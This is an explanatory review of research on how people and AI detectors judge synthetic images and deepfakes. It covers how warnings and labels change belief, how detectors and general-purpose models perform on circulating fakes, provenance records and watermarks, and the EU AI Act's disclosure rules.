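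It may be harder to reassure people that a picture is real than to make them doubt it. Pipeline Mag also describes an experiment by Yang, Liu and colleagues in which 276 people saw product pages. An "AI-generated" watermark made a power bank's page seem less authentic, but there was no clear effect when the researchers combined that page with one for perfume. A "human-generated" watermark had no significant effect on how people saw the pictures.

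#### Impostor bias

*GenAI Mirage* (2023) introduced the term "impostor bias" for a change in how people see real media once they know what AI can do. *Human Behavior and Emerging Technologies*, an announcement from IPLAB, the research group behind the paper, defines it as a tendency to systematically distrust the authenticity of images or to misattribute them. The group then set out to measure this bias in *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2025), in which 746 people tried to tell AI-generated images from photographs in five versions of a questionnaire. Average accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 55.5%.

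Casu and colleagues report that they confirmed impostor bias, because participants consistently doubted the AI-generated images more. This does not fit their own definition very well, since someone with a little skill and no bias would also doubt synthetic images more than real ones. To show that awareness of AI breeds distrust, the researchers would need to find that people doubt real photographs more when they have AI in mind. Ternovski and colleagues ran a test closer to this with video.

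Their second finding is that participants often changed their answers after seeing an algorithm's suggestion. IPLAB adds that they did so even when the suggestion was wrong. Men did this more than women in all five versions. People who are unsure about a picture seem ready to accept an outside judgment, so one confident but mistaken claim that a real photograph is synthetic could persuade many of them.

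### When more doubt is reasonable

A fall in trust is not harmful in itself. If the share of synthetic pictures in a feed rises from 5% to 50%, a viewer who goes on trusting pictures as before will be wrong half the time. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold for calling a picture synthetic. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and π is the share of synthetic pictures, the best response bias is

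c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

The viewer who judges 70% of both kinds correctly has a d′ of about 1.05. When 5% of pictures are synthetic, the best c for this viewer is about 2.8, which favours "real" so strongly that they would call only about one picture in 1,000 synthetic. When half are synthetic, the best c is zero, and they should call half of the pictures synthetic. An ideal viewer would thus become far more suspicious with no change in their ability to tell the pictures apart. A survey that recorded only average trust would make this adjustment look like a collapse in trust.

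The right amount of doubt also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An employee whose chief executive asks on a video call for a secret money transfer should be suspicious even if nearly all such calls are genuine, because one missed fake can cost millions and calling back takes a few minutes. Mistaking a fake picture of a kitchen for a real one, or a real one for a fake, does little harm.

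A warning is therefore better judged by whether it widens the gap between belief in true things and belief in false ones. The warning used by Ternovski and colleagues fails this test. The tips about synthetic images that Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu tried pass it, even though they also reduced belief in true headlines. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues cannot measure this gap, because every scandal in them was real and every denial false. But if people keep trusting a real video when a politician falsely calls it fake, they may also keep trusting a deepfake when its victim truthfully denies it.

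The evidence does not establish that doubt is the greater harm overall. Fraud has cost companies millions, while the evidence for the liar's dividend comes mostly from written stories. No experiment covered here followed people long enough to see whether their trust in real pictures declines. The view is stronger where fakes are still rare and the picture is surprising but real, as with the clip of Romney.

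Reasonable doubt also means that someone who cannot tell whether a clip is real withholds judgement until they can check where it came from. But among those who watched Romney, the share who neither agreed nor disagreed that the clip was fake fell from 45.9% without the warning about deepfakes to 40.6% with it, as more people decided the clip was fake.

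## Whether knowing that a picture is fake removes its influence

In experiments, a warning usually weakens a deepfake's influence without removing all of it, even though someone who knows that a recorded confession never took place has no reason to treat it as evidence. Poor detection is therefore only part of the problem with deepfakes, and a reliable label would not fully solve it.

### A confession that viewers knew was fake

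Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, and preregistered their predictions and methods for all three. In the first two, Americans watched a one-minute video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. The researchers filmed an actor for the real version and swapped in another actor's face for the deepfake. For a control version, they covered the incriminating words with noise from a slot machine. In the third experiment, British participants saw a fictional vegan influencer confess that someone had seen her eating meat.

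Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". After watching it, everyone rated whether the person was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". Zero is the natural answer for someone who has seen only a fake confession.

The second experiment is the most informative, because it included both unwarned viewers and the control video. The table gives the average guilt ratings.

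| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Confession masked | −0.29 | – | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised guilt 2.43 points above the control. With the specific warning, it still raised guilt by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect. Only 34 people saw this combination, and the remaining influence could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. But the other experiments also suggest that some influence remains after a warning. In the first, warned viewers averaged 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the control video. In the third, which had no control video, they averaged 1.04, compared with 2.00 for people who saw the real video without a warning.

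Clark and Lewandowsky then looked only at warned viewers who agreed that the video was a deepfake. These viewers' average guilt ratings were 0.87, 0.43 and 0.67 in the three experiments. In their written explanations, roughly half relied on what the person said in the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

Some of these viewers were not certain that the video was fake. The researchers appear to have counted anyone who answered "maybe yes". Someone who thinks a confession might be fake can reasonably remain somewhat suspicious of the person confessing. In the second experiment, the group also included people who had read only the general warning.

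Carter was a fictional man in a fictional deepfake, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this "nested fiction" may have invited participants to use the video as part of the story. They note that filmgoers judge characters guilty of crimes on screen even though the film is invented. They use this to defend fictional scenarios, but it also shows why a participant might ignore the warning. When people are asked about a character who exists only in a video, the video is the obvious source for an answer. This can't explain everything, because the warning lowered guilt ratings by 1.5 points, and it would not have mattered to people who treated the confession purely as a film scene. The written explanations also showed no confusion about the setup, but the researchers accept that they cannot rule it out.

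The general warning did not make people more likely to call the deepfake fake, but it lowered their judgments of guilt almost as much as the specific warning did. Evidently, people can rely less on a video without deciding that it is fake. Both warnings also lowered judgments of guilt when the confession was real, so a mistaken label would help a guilty person. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings.

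### Discrediting the witness as well

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deepfake warning works better when viewers also have a reason to distrust the person on screen. (Clark and Lewandowsky are among the co-authors, so this is not an independent check of their work.) Each of the two experiments had 1,250 participants in the UK, who read about a fictional hit-and-run crash. The text mentioned a local politician, Christian Whittaker, only as someone who had complained about dangerous roads. Most participants then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman said she had seen Whittaker at the wheel.

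In the first experiment, the woman had either a British or an Indian accent. The Indian accent led to higher guilt ratings, and people were less inclined to think the video was a deepfake. The researchers had expected the Indian accent to weaken the accusation, because earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign accents less. British listeners may have found it easier to hear flaws in a synthetic voice with a familiar accent.

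In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Viewers gave lower guilt ratings when she was introduced as the socialite, and also when they were warned that the video was a deepfake. The warning made less difference for the socialite, probably because viewers already believed her less. Together, the warning and the socialite introduction reduced the deepfake's effect by only about half, compared with its effect on unwarned viewers who thought she was a doctor.

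The published statistics imply that the woman's reputation affected warned viewers about half as much as it affected unwarned ones. Logically, it should not matter to anyone who accepts the warning, because if the video is fake, she never made the accusation. Many warned viewers still seem to have judged whether she was a credible witness.

Some of the remaining influence may be reasonable. The control group saw no accusation and had no reason to suspect Whittaker. A viewer who moved from "definitely not" to "impossible to say" after watching the deepfake would raise the average without being fooled. The warning also described the video's content only as "likely to be false", which left open the possibility that it was true.

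### Politicians whom viewers already knew

Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and three colleagues avoided the problem of fictional people by using real politicians. Their study, *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), appeared in *Communication Research*. According to PsyPost, more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands answered three surveys over about a week in 2021. Each person saw either a genuine political address or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman, sympathizing with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, verbally attacking immigrants.

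Participants found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, since opponents already thought poorly of them. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not repair the politician's reputation. Tips on spotting false news, which some participants read beforehand, had almost no effect.

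However, most of the harm had faded by the end of the week. Both politicians were well known, so people may have returned to their earlier opinions, which they could not do for someone they had never heard of.

A low believability rating also does not prove that viewers knew the video was fake. *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) analysed what 601 people wrote after watching political deepfakes. People who doubted a plausible deepfake mostly thought that the politician was being insincere. They rejected the message but accepted that the politician had delivered it, which gave them a reason to think less of the politician. The Pelosi and Buma videos were so out of character that more viewers probably suspected a fake, but mistaking a deepfake for insincerity could still explain part of the damage.

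In Dan's experiment with invented scandals, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm that fake videos did to politicians' reputations, and sometimes eliminated it. The content of the fact-checks may explain why this result differs from those of the Pelosi and Buma experiments, where, according to PsyPost, the fact-checks refuted the statements in the videos point by point. Showing that a claim about immigrants is wrong does little for a politician who still appears to have made it, while a fact-check of an alleged bribe can clear the politician directly.

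### Why a known fake may still count

Information can still affect people's judgement after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call continued influence. Clark and Lewandowsky cite research showing that inadmissible evidence can sway jurors even when a judge tells them to disregard it.

Spearing and colleagues explain continued influence by proposing that people build a mental model of what happened and who caused it. If a correction removes the culprit without naming another, it leaves a gap, which people may find so uncomfortable that they fill it with the discredited information. This explanation fits the hit-and-run, where there was no other suspect. It fits the bribery video less well, because the confession was the only sign of a bribe, so a viewer who discarded it would have had no crime left to explain.

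The video may instead leave viewers with a feeling about the person that correcting the facts does not remove. Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even less of her, although the second viewing did not make her words more believable. An experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues also suggests that unpleasant feelings are harder to remove than pleasant ones. They showed people genuine photographs of faces and described some as AI-generated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. The usual emotional response to a smile largely disappeared from early brain activity when people thought the smile was fake, but the response to angry faces did not change. Deepfakes meant to discredit someone rely on unpleasant feelings, so labels might be least effective on the deepfakes for which they matter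 most, though nobody in that experiment saw a deepfake.

People may also treat a fake as a clue to something true. A viewer might suppose that nobody would bother to fake a man's confession unless there were already rumours about him. Amy Kremer, the Republican who kept her post of the girl with the puppy after Hurricane Helene, similarly defended it as a picture of real suffering. But the existence of a fake is poor evidence against its target, because a forger has as much reason to invent a scandal as to illustrate a real one.

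These experiments were not designed to separate the three explanations, but small changes to them could do so. If people are filling a gap, naming another driver should clear Whittaker. If the cause is a feeling, the effect should fade over days even when people remember the video well. If people are treating the fake as a clue, telling them who made it and why should reduce its influence. Spearing and colleagues suggest testing warnings that include this information.

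### Why corrections of false headlines seem to work better

Corrections look more effective in research on headlines. When Guo, Zhong and Hu told people which headlines were false, belief in them fell by about half. But the warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect, so the two results may not be far apart. One team emphasizes how much influence a correction removes, and the other how much remains. (The percentages are not strictly comparable, because Guo and his co-authors did not measure what people would have believed without seeing the headlines.)

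Telling people that a headline is false denies the claim itself, while a deepfake label only describes how the video was made. A man whose confession to taking a bribe was faked may still have taken the bribe.

The researchers also asked different kinds of question. In the headline experiment, participants rated the same statements that the researchers had just corrected, so they only needed to remember the correction. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants had to work out for themselves what a fake confession implied about a man's guilt. People can easily accept a correction when asked about it directly but fail to apply it to a related question. The headlines were also about subjects such as animals and natural disasters, and a false report of a flood, for example, doesn't make anyone a suspect or damage anyone's reputation.

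If this is right, a correction should deny the claim as well as identify the video as fake. For example, "There is no evidence that Carter took a bribe, and this video is a deepfake" should work better than the label "AI-generated".

### How the wording of a label changes belief

Most social media labels are much less forceful than the warnings in these experiments. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds, whereas a label on a post is often small and easy to miss.

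In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested more realistic labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or respond to the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

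Every label reduced belief, but the size of the drop depended on the wording. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. A "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27 and a "false" label by 0.23, though the difference between "false" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, the largest drop (0.34) came from a label saying both that the image was generated with AI and that it could mislead people.

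The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on people's willingness to share a post, but "manipulated" and "false" both reduced it. The words probably suggest different things about motive. In earlier work by Epstein and colleagues, people took "manipulated" to mean that somebody intended to mislead, and "AI generated" to describe only how the picture was made. People who share a picture because it is funny or supports their side have little reason to stop when they learn that a computer made it.

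The reason given for using AI can also change how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and Lu with synthetic news images. People responded more favourably when the news organization said it used AI to protect somebody's privacy than when it said it did so to save money or gave no reason. The synthetic images still lowered trust in the organization compared with photographs.

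There is less evidence on label placement. Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs that differed in position, colour, tone and level of detail. All ten led people to think that the content was AI-generated or edited. The design affected how much people trusted the label, but adding a label did not change how they engaged with the post.

### What labels do to other pictures

Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading synthetic images, so their experiments could not show what labels do to true claims or to real photographs. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested these cases by showing 1,354 participants news posts that made true or false claims, each with either a synthetic image or one made by a person.

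The labels made people less likely to believe false claims shown with labelled synthetic images, as supporters of labelling hope. But the labels also made people less willing to believe true claims shown with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made ones. People were using the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it showed only where the picture came from.

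Labels on text cause a similar confusion. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the label lowers trust even in headlines that are true or written by people, because readers assume that AI wrote the whole article. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels led a representative sample of British adults to see content as less accurate, but had little other effect.

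The increase in belief in unlabelled claims resembles the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues found with misinformation warnings. When some stories carry a warning, people trust the others more because they assume somebody has checked them.

Part of this extra trust is justified. Suppose that half of the pictures in a feed are synthetic, and that the platform labels 80% of the synthetic pictures and none of the photographs. Of every 1,000 pictures, 600 have no label, and 100 of those are synthetic. The chance that an unlabelled picture is synthetic is one in six, compared with one in two before labelling. People are therefore right to be more confident that a camera took it, but they also mistakenly become more confident in the caption, even though a real photograph can easily accompany a false story.

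Other experiments have found instead that exposing a fake makes people doubt other material too. In *After Deception*, German participants' trust in media fell after they learned that a clip they had just seen or heard was a deepfake. This happened with audio, ordinary video and 360-degree video, but not among people who had received genuine clips. Spearing and colleagues likewise found that people who had read the deepfake warning put less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness.

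The two effects may depend on what viewers think a missing label means. On a platform that labels many posts, people can take a missing label as a sign that a picture has passed a check. Someone who learns about a single deepfake is reminded that they can be fooled and has no such system to rely on.

### How a label affects the way people look at a face

Questionnaires record what people report after seeing a label, but not how they look at the picture. In a laboratory experiment, Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people (average age 26) as they looked at 240 faces, half of them synthetic. Each face appeared for four seconds with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label, and some of the labels were wrong.

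The clearest effects were on eye movements. When a face had a label, people's gaze rested on each spot for about 5% less time. Labels also led people to look at about 4% more spots on synthetic faces, but made almost no difference to the number on real faces. People did not spend longer on the picture overall. The label sat in the bottom right corner, so reading it meant looking away from the middle of the face.

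The brain recordings used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Mitrevska and colleagues report that labels increased an early response linked to attention, and that wrong labels increased a slightly later one linked to re-evaluating the image. Both effects were small, and the range of plausible values for each included zero. A third, later response, linked to emotion, did not change.

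Brain activity did not clearly differ between real and synthetic faces. The researchers conclude that viewers could not reliably tell from a face whether its label was wrong. This conclusion is hard to accept, because they had chosen synthetic faces that an earlier group of 169 people had recognized as AI-generated. It also conflicts with their result for wrong labels, since a viewer's brain can respond to a mismatch only if it has detected something about whether the face is real or synthetic.

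The faces were plain portraits of strangers, with no confession or scandal attached, so there was little emotion for a label to reduce. The unchanged emotional response therefore does not show that a deepfake would have the same emotional effect with a label as without one. The eye movements matter more for label design. If people have to look away from a picture to read its label, many who scroll past in less than four seconds may never read it.

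## What detection tools and provenance records can do that people cannot

People are bad at recognizing the most convincing synthetic pictures, but two kinds of technology can help. A detector is a program that examines a picture and estimates whether a generator made it. A provenance record is signed data or a hidden mark, attached to the file, that shows where the picture came from. Both can work on pictures with no visible errors, but both miss many of the fakes that people share.

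### How a detector works

Most detectors are neural networks that developers train on two large collections, one of photographs and one of synthetic pictures. Training adjusts the network until it gives synthetic pictures high scores and photographs low ones. The network can use any difference between the two collections, because nobody gives it a list of errors to look for. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, used 162,000 photographs and 209,000 synthetic pictures, and started from networks that could already recognize everyday objects.

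Many of the differences that detectors use are invisible to people. Generators usually build a picture by enlarging a smaller grid of numbers, which can leave a faint, regular pattern in how neighbouring pixels vary. Some detectors convert the picture into frequencies, which describe how rapidly brightness changes across it, because this makes such patterns easier to detect. This works especially well on images made by GANs. Other detectors examine edges and textures. A visible error, such as a hand with six fingers, may affect a detector's score, but detection doesn't depend on one. In *Is this real?*, an algorithm sorted face images with excellent accuracy, while people did no better than chance.

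Statistical traces are also easy to lose. Compressing, shrinking or screenshotting a picture destroys fine detail, including the traces. A new generator may leave different traces. If somebody uses AI to change one corner of a photograph, most of the pixels still come from a camera.

A detector can also learn the wrong difference between real and synthetic images. If all the real photographs in its training set were compressed and none of the synthetic images were, it could score well by recognizing compression, but it would then mistake a compressed fake for a real photograph.

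Results from Poletti and colleagues suggest that a detector can fit too closely to the generators it was trained on. They made three versions of one network, retraining more of its layers each time. The version with the most retraining scored above 99 out of 100 on pictures from Midjourney 5.2 and Stable Diffusion XL. On GLIDE, an older generator that was not in the training set, it scored 75, while the other two versions scored 85 and 86.

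### Scores on pictures that people have shared

Developers sometimes report very high accuracy for their detectors. Roca and colleagues at Microsoft write that their team's detector was right more than 95% of the time on both real and synthetic images, compared with 62% for the players of their game. They do not explain how they chose the test images or whether the detector had trained on images from the same generators.

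*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on images that had circulated online, mostly as apparent evidence for a claim. Automated searches of news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media posts found the candidates. Human reviewers accepted an image as fake only if there was evidence about that particular image, such as an admission by its creator, a published investigation or the original photograph. The final set had 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 photographs of similar subjects.

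The researchers tested ten conventional detectors, six language models adapted to detect fakes, and eight general-purpose AI models, such as Gemini, that can answer questions about a picture. Balanced accuracy is the average of a tool's accuracy on fakes and its accuracy on photographs, so guessing would give 50%.

| Type of detector | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
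|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 28% | 12% | 58% |
| Adapted language models | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| General-purpose models | 52% | 6% | 73% |
| Best single model (Gemini-3.8-Flash) | 60% | 2% | 79% |

In a feed where 5% of pictures are synthetic, about 11% of the average conventional detector's flags would be correct, no better than the human viewer in the earlier calculation. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the figure would be about 67%.

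A detector can score 95% on one collection and fail on another, so these results are consistent with Microsoft's figure. PE-518, one of the conventional detectors, averaged 95% across eight earlier image collections. On the circulating images, its balanced accuracy was 61%, and it caught only 23% of the fakes. Microsoft's detector was not among the 24, so nobody knows how far its score would have dropped.

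The test images are probably harder to classify than those in an ordinary feed, because Yu and colleagues left out obviously stylized artwork and many of their fakes had drawn attention from journalists or fact-checkers. But the training data for some of the general-purpose models may have included these images, or articles exposing the fakes, which would raise the models' scores.

#### Small edits

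Twenty of the fakes were edited versions of photographs that the researchers also had. A detector passed this part of the test only if it accepted the original and rejected the edit. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the detectors accepted both.

In one of these edits, AI removed two parked vehicles from a photograph of a storefront. Somebody then submitted the edited photograph as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared, according to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News. None of the 24 detectors told the edited version from the original.

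#### Captions, watermarks and knowledge of events

General-purpose models did best partly because they used more than the picture. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the post as it appeared online and a version cropped to the image itself. Cropping raised the share of fakes that conventional detectors caught by 5 percentage points, but lowered the share that general-purpose models caught by 13 points. The drop was 45 points for the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim. One GPT model rejected a picture of a train because it had the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the cropped version as plausible news footage.

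These models can also compare a picture with what they have learned about the world. Given a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, the model Kimi-K3 listed odd letters and flames, along with the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. This check still works when a generator leaves no visible trace, but not for events the model has no information about, which include most private events and today's news.

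#### Judging accounts instead of single pictures

A platform can get more out of a weak detector by combining its results across posts. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that ran on every post with more than 500 views on one platform, or millions of posts a day. The platform added up the results for each account. If an account had too much AI-generated material, the platform showed fewer of its posts to new and occasional users, unless the account had high engagement.

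Suppose that the platform used the average conventional detector from Yu and colleagues' test. An account that posted 100 synthetic pictures would receive about 28 flags, and one that posted 100 photographs would receive about 12. The platform could usually tell these accounts apart, although a flag on any one picture would mean little. (This works less well if an account's pictures are so alike that the detector makes the same mistake on all of them.)

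The platform's researchers report that views among occasional users rose by 0.21%. This shows that the change did not put people off, but it does not measure how often the detector was right. Their detector scored 86% on Chameleon, a collection of realistic synthetic images and photographs. Two of the conventional detectors that Yu and colleagues tested had scored over 90% on Chameleon, but their balanced accuracy on the circulating images was just over 60%.

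### Good eyesight and a badly placed threshold

The best AI models are now better than people at some versions of the task. Kim and colleagues gave 19 general-purpose models the same portraits that 1,667 adults had judged, along with the same four labelled examples. In June 2026 the best models only matched people in their twenties and thirties. In July a new model, GPT-5.6-sol, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

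The same model did much worse in Yu and colleagues' test, where its balanced accuracy was 69% and it caught only 41% of the fakes. That test used circulating images from many sources, including some with small edits, and the model received no examples beforehand. The portraits, by contrast, each showed a single face and came from two generators available in July 2025.

Another new model, Claude Fable 5, caught all 132 synthetic portraits but also called 23% of the photographs synthetic. Its sensitivity was the highest that Kim and colleagues report (a d′ of 3.41, against about 2.4 for young adults), but it answered "AI" too readily, so its score of 88.6% was no better than that of people in their twenties. Claude Opus 4.8 favored that answer even more, giving it for 87% of all the portraits. Llama 4 Maverick erred the other way, accepting nearly every photograph as real but catching only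 9% of the portraits from ChatGPT. People of all ages showed almost no bias toward either answer.

A chatbot's answer about whether a picture is real may therefore reflect the chatbot's leaning more than the picture itself. The answers also vary between attempts. When Kim and colleagues ran the test six times with different labelled examples, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits. Some of this variation was random and would have occurred even with the same examples.

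### People and machines together

People and machines make different mistakes, so each can sometimes correct the other. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this with the detector that won a competition with more than 2,000 teams. The test used 50 ten-second videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes. The deepfakes and the detector are now several years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

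The detector judged 80% of the videos correctly, and recruited participants judged 66% correctly. But when the researchers averaged the participants' answers to each video, the averaged answers were right 76% of the time. For people who had found the website themselves and judged at least ten videos, the averaged answers were right 86% of the time. Averaging cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it doesn't help when most people make the same mistake.

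After giving a first answer, participants saw the detector's estimate and could change their minds. This raised the recruited participants' accuracy from 66% to 73%. But people also followed the detector when it was wrong. It gave a deepfake of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un only a 2% chance of being fake, and the share of correct answers fell from 56% to 34% after participants saw that estimate. People were better placed than the detector to judge that video because they could consider whether Kim would speak English or say such a thing.

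#### Synthetic legal evidence

In a more recent comparison, Tan and colleagues used the pictures of damaged goods, receipts and deliveries that their 136 participants had judged. Four general-purpose models judged all 200 photographs and 1,200 synthetic images in the same format and gave reasons for their answers.

| | Synthetic images caught | Photographs accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
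| People | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 100% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32% | 100% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32% | 100% | 66% |

With photographs and synthetic images weighted equally, all four models did at least slightly better than people. Tan and colleagues emphasize the models' overall accuracy, which was between 42% and 64%. That figure understates how well the models did, because six sevenths of the pictures were synthetic and the models were heavily biased towards labelling pictures "real".

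However, the models did much worse than people on the most realistic pictures. They caught an average of 6% of the images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, while people caught 48.5%. The models' confidence ratings were also misleading. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence at five out of seven, but only 29% of the time when it rated it at seven.

Three programs built to detect synthetic images did even worse, catching 0%, 1% and 9% of them. Two of the programs use methods from 2020 and 2023, which predate all six generators. Their results are better evidence of how quickly detectors become outdated than of what current ones can do.

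Adding more models helped little, because they tended to miss the same pictures. All four missed the same 39% of the synthetic images; if their mistakes had been unrelated, all four would have missed only about 10%. People's mistakes varied more. One participant rejected a synthetic picture of burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve the two together, but all four models confidently called it real. On receipts, however, Gemini 3 Flash was right about 90% of the time and people about 61%, because people often mistook ordinary creases and warping for signs of forgery.

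On 19% of the images, most people were right and most models wrong, and on 10% it was the reverse. Both majorities were wrong on 15%. Someone who always knew which majority to believe would therefore be right on about 85% of the images, but in practice nobody knows that in advance.

A simpler rule is to take a model seriously when it calls an image synthetic and to give little weight to its judgment that an image is real. None of the four models called any of the 200 photographs synthetic, and in Yu and colleagues' test six of the eight general-purpose models wrongly flagged fewer than 6% of photographs. The rule would fail with a model like Claude Opus 4.8, so anyone using the rule needs to know whether their model tends to err towards "synthetic" or "real".

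### Whether explanations help

An explanation of a detector's score might help people notice when the detector is wrong. Poletti and colleagues studied the related question of whether detectors rely on the same parts of a picture that people find suspicious. They showed 100 people a set of 52 synthetic images and asked them to mark one or two places that looked artificial and say why. They then compared the marks with heat maps from 16 explanation methods. A heat map highlights the areas that most affected a detector's score.

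The heat maps matched participants' marks most closely for pictures without people. When a picture showed a person, participants mostly marked the person, especially the face and hands, while the detectors often relied on other areas. The researchers also compared the heat maps with the marks for each kind of reason participants gave. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best result was 0.38, for errors of texture and detail, while nonsensical writing scored only 0.22. A heat map is therefore unlikely to highlight a garbled sign that a person would mention.

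The experiment did not test whether explanations improve judgement, because every image was synthetic and participants gave their own explanations instead of using a detector's. *EviDet* (2026) describes a system that explains its verdicts in words, and reports a blind comparison in which 12 people judged its explanations of 30 images against those of another system. The paper concludes that the system's explanations are more reliable and faithful. But people's preferences cannot establish this, because a convincing explanation may have nothing to do with how the detector reached its verdict.

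Explanations in words warrant caution. Kim and colleagues found that the features models mentioned matched their verdict, whether or not it was right. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, 96% of GPT-5.1's explanations for answering "real" used stock phrases such as "no AI artifacts visible". A proper test would give some people a detector's verdict alone and others the verdict with an explanation, and include enough wrong verdicts to see whether the explanation helps people reject them.

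### Signed records and hidden watermarks

Provenance records avoid the problem of guessing from appearance. The best-known standard for signed records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It works roughly as follows:

1. When a camera takes a picture or a generator makes one, the software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the picture.
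2. The software puts the hash in a record with details of how the picture was made, and signs the record with a secret key.
3. If somebody edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed entry describing the change.
4. A platform or viewer's software recalculates the hash and uses a public key to check the signature. If the picture or the record has changed without a new signature, the check fails.

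A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. It cannot show that the scene was genuine, because somebody could use a signing camera to photograph a synthetic picture on a screen.

Google's SynthID hides a watermark in images from Google's generators by making tiny pixel changes that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. Because a watermark like this is part of the picture itself, it can survive when somebody copies the picture without its provenance record. Yu and colleagues accepted watermark findings published by fact-checkers as evidence. In one case, a watermark helped to confirm that a plausible picture of somebody arriving at a hospital involved AI.

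#### Where the records fail

Signed records are easy to lose. Groh and colleagues note that deepfakes typically first appear on social media without the data that would help trace them. Taking a screenshot creates a new file with none of the original's records.

Many generators do not add marks. According to Tan and colleagues, some commercial ones have not adopted the standards, and people who run an openly available model on their own computer can skip the watermark. Tan and colleagues also describe how even a watermark in the pixels can be removed by passing the picture through a second generator, which repaints it slightly and leaves it looking the same.

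A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a picture is real or that it is synthetic. Most genuine photographs have no signed record, and a forger can choose a generator that leaves no mark. Even if 95% of synthetic pictures were marked, deliberate fakes would come disproportionately from the other 5%. Finding a generator's watermark is much more informative, because a picture rarely acquires one by accident.

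Signed records may be most useful for defending real pictures. A news photographer accused of faking a picture could produce the signed original, which is stronger evidence than an expert's opinion of the pixels. But if people come to expect a signature, they may unfairly doubt a bystander whose phone does not add one.

### What the law requires

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, summarizes the two main duties that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now imposes for synthetic media. Providers of many generators, such as the companies that develop them, must mark AI-generated or manipulated output in a form that software can read. Deployers, the people or organizations that use these systems, must disclose certain deepfakes.

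These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The Commission said in a press release that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. That extension, which has now ended, covered only the technical measures for marking and detection, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so it did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes.

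Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that calls for several layers of marking. The layers are useful because a watermark may survive a screenshot that removes a signed record.

U.S. disclosure rules for political advertising vary by state, which is why Ridout and Franz found so many undisclosed AI-generated ads before the 2026 midterms.

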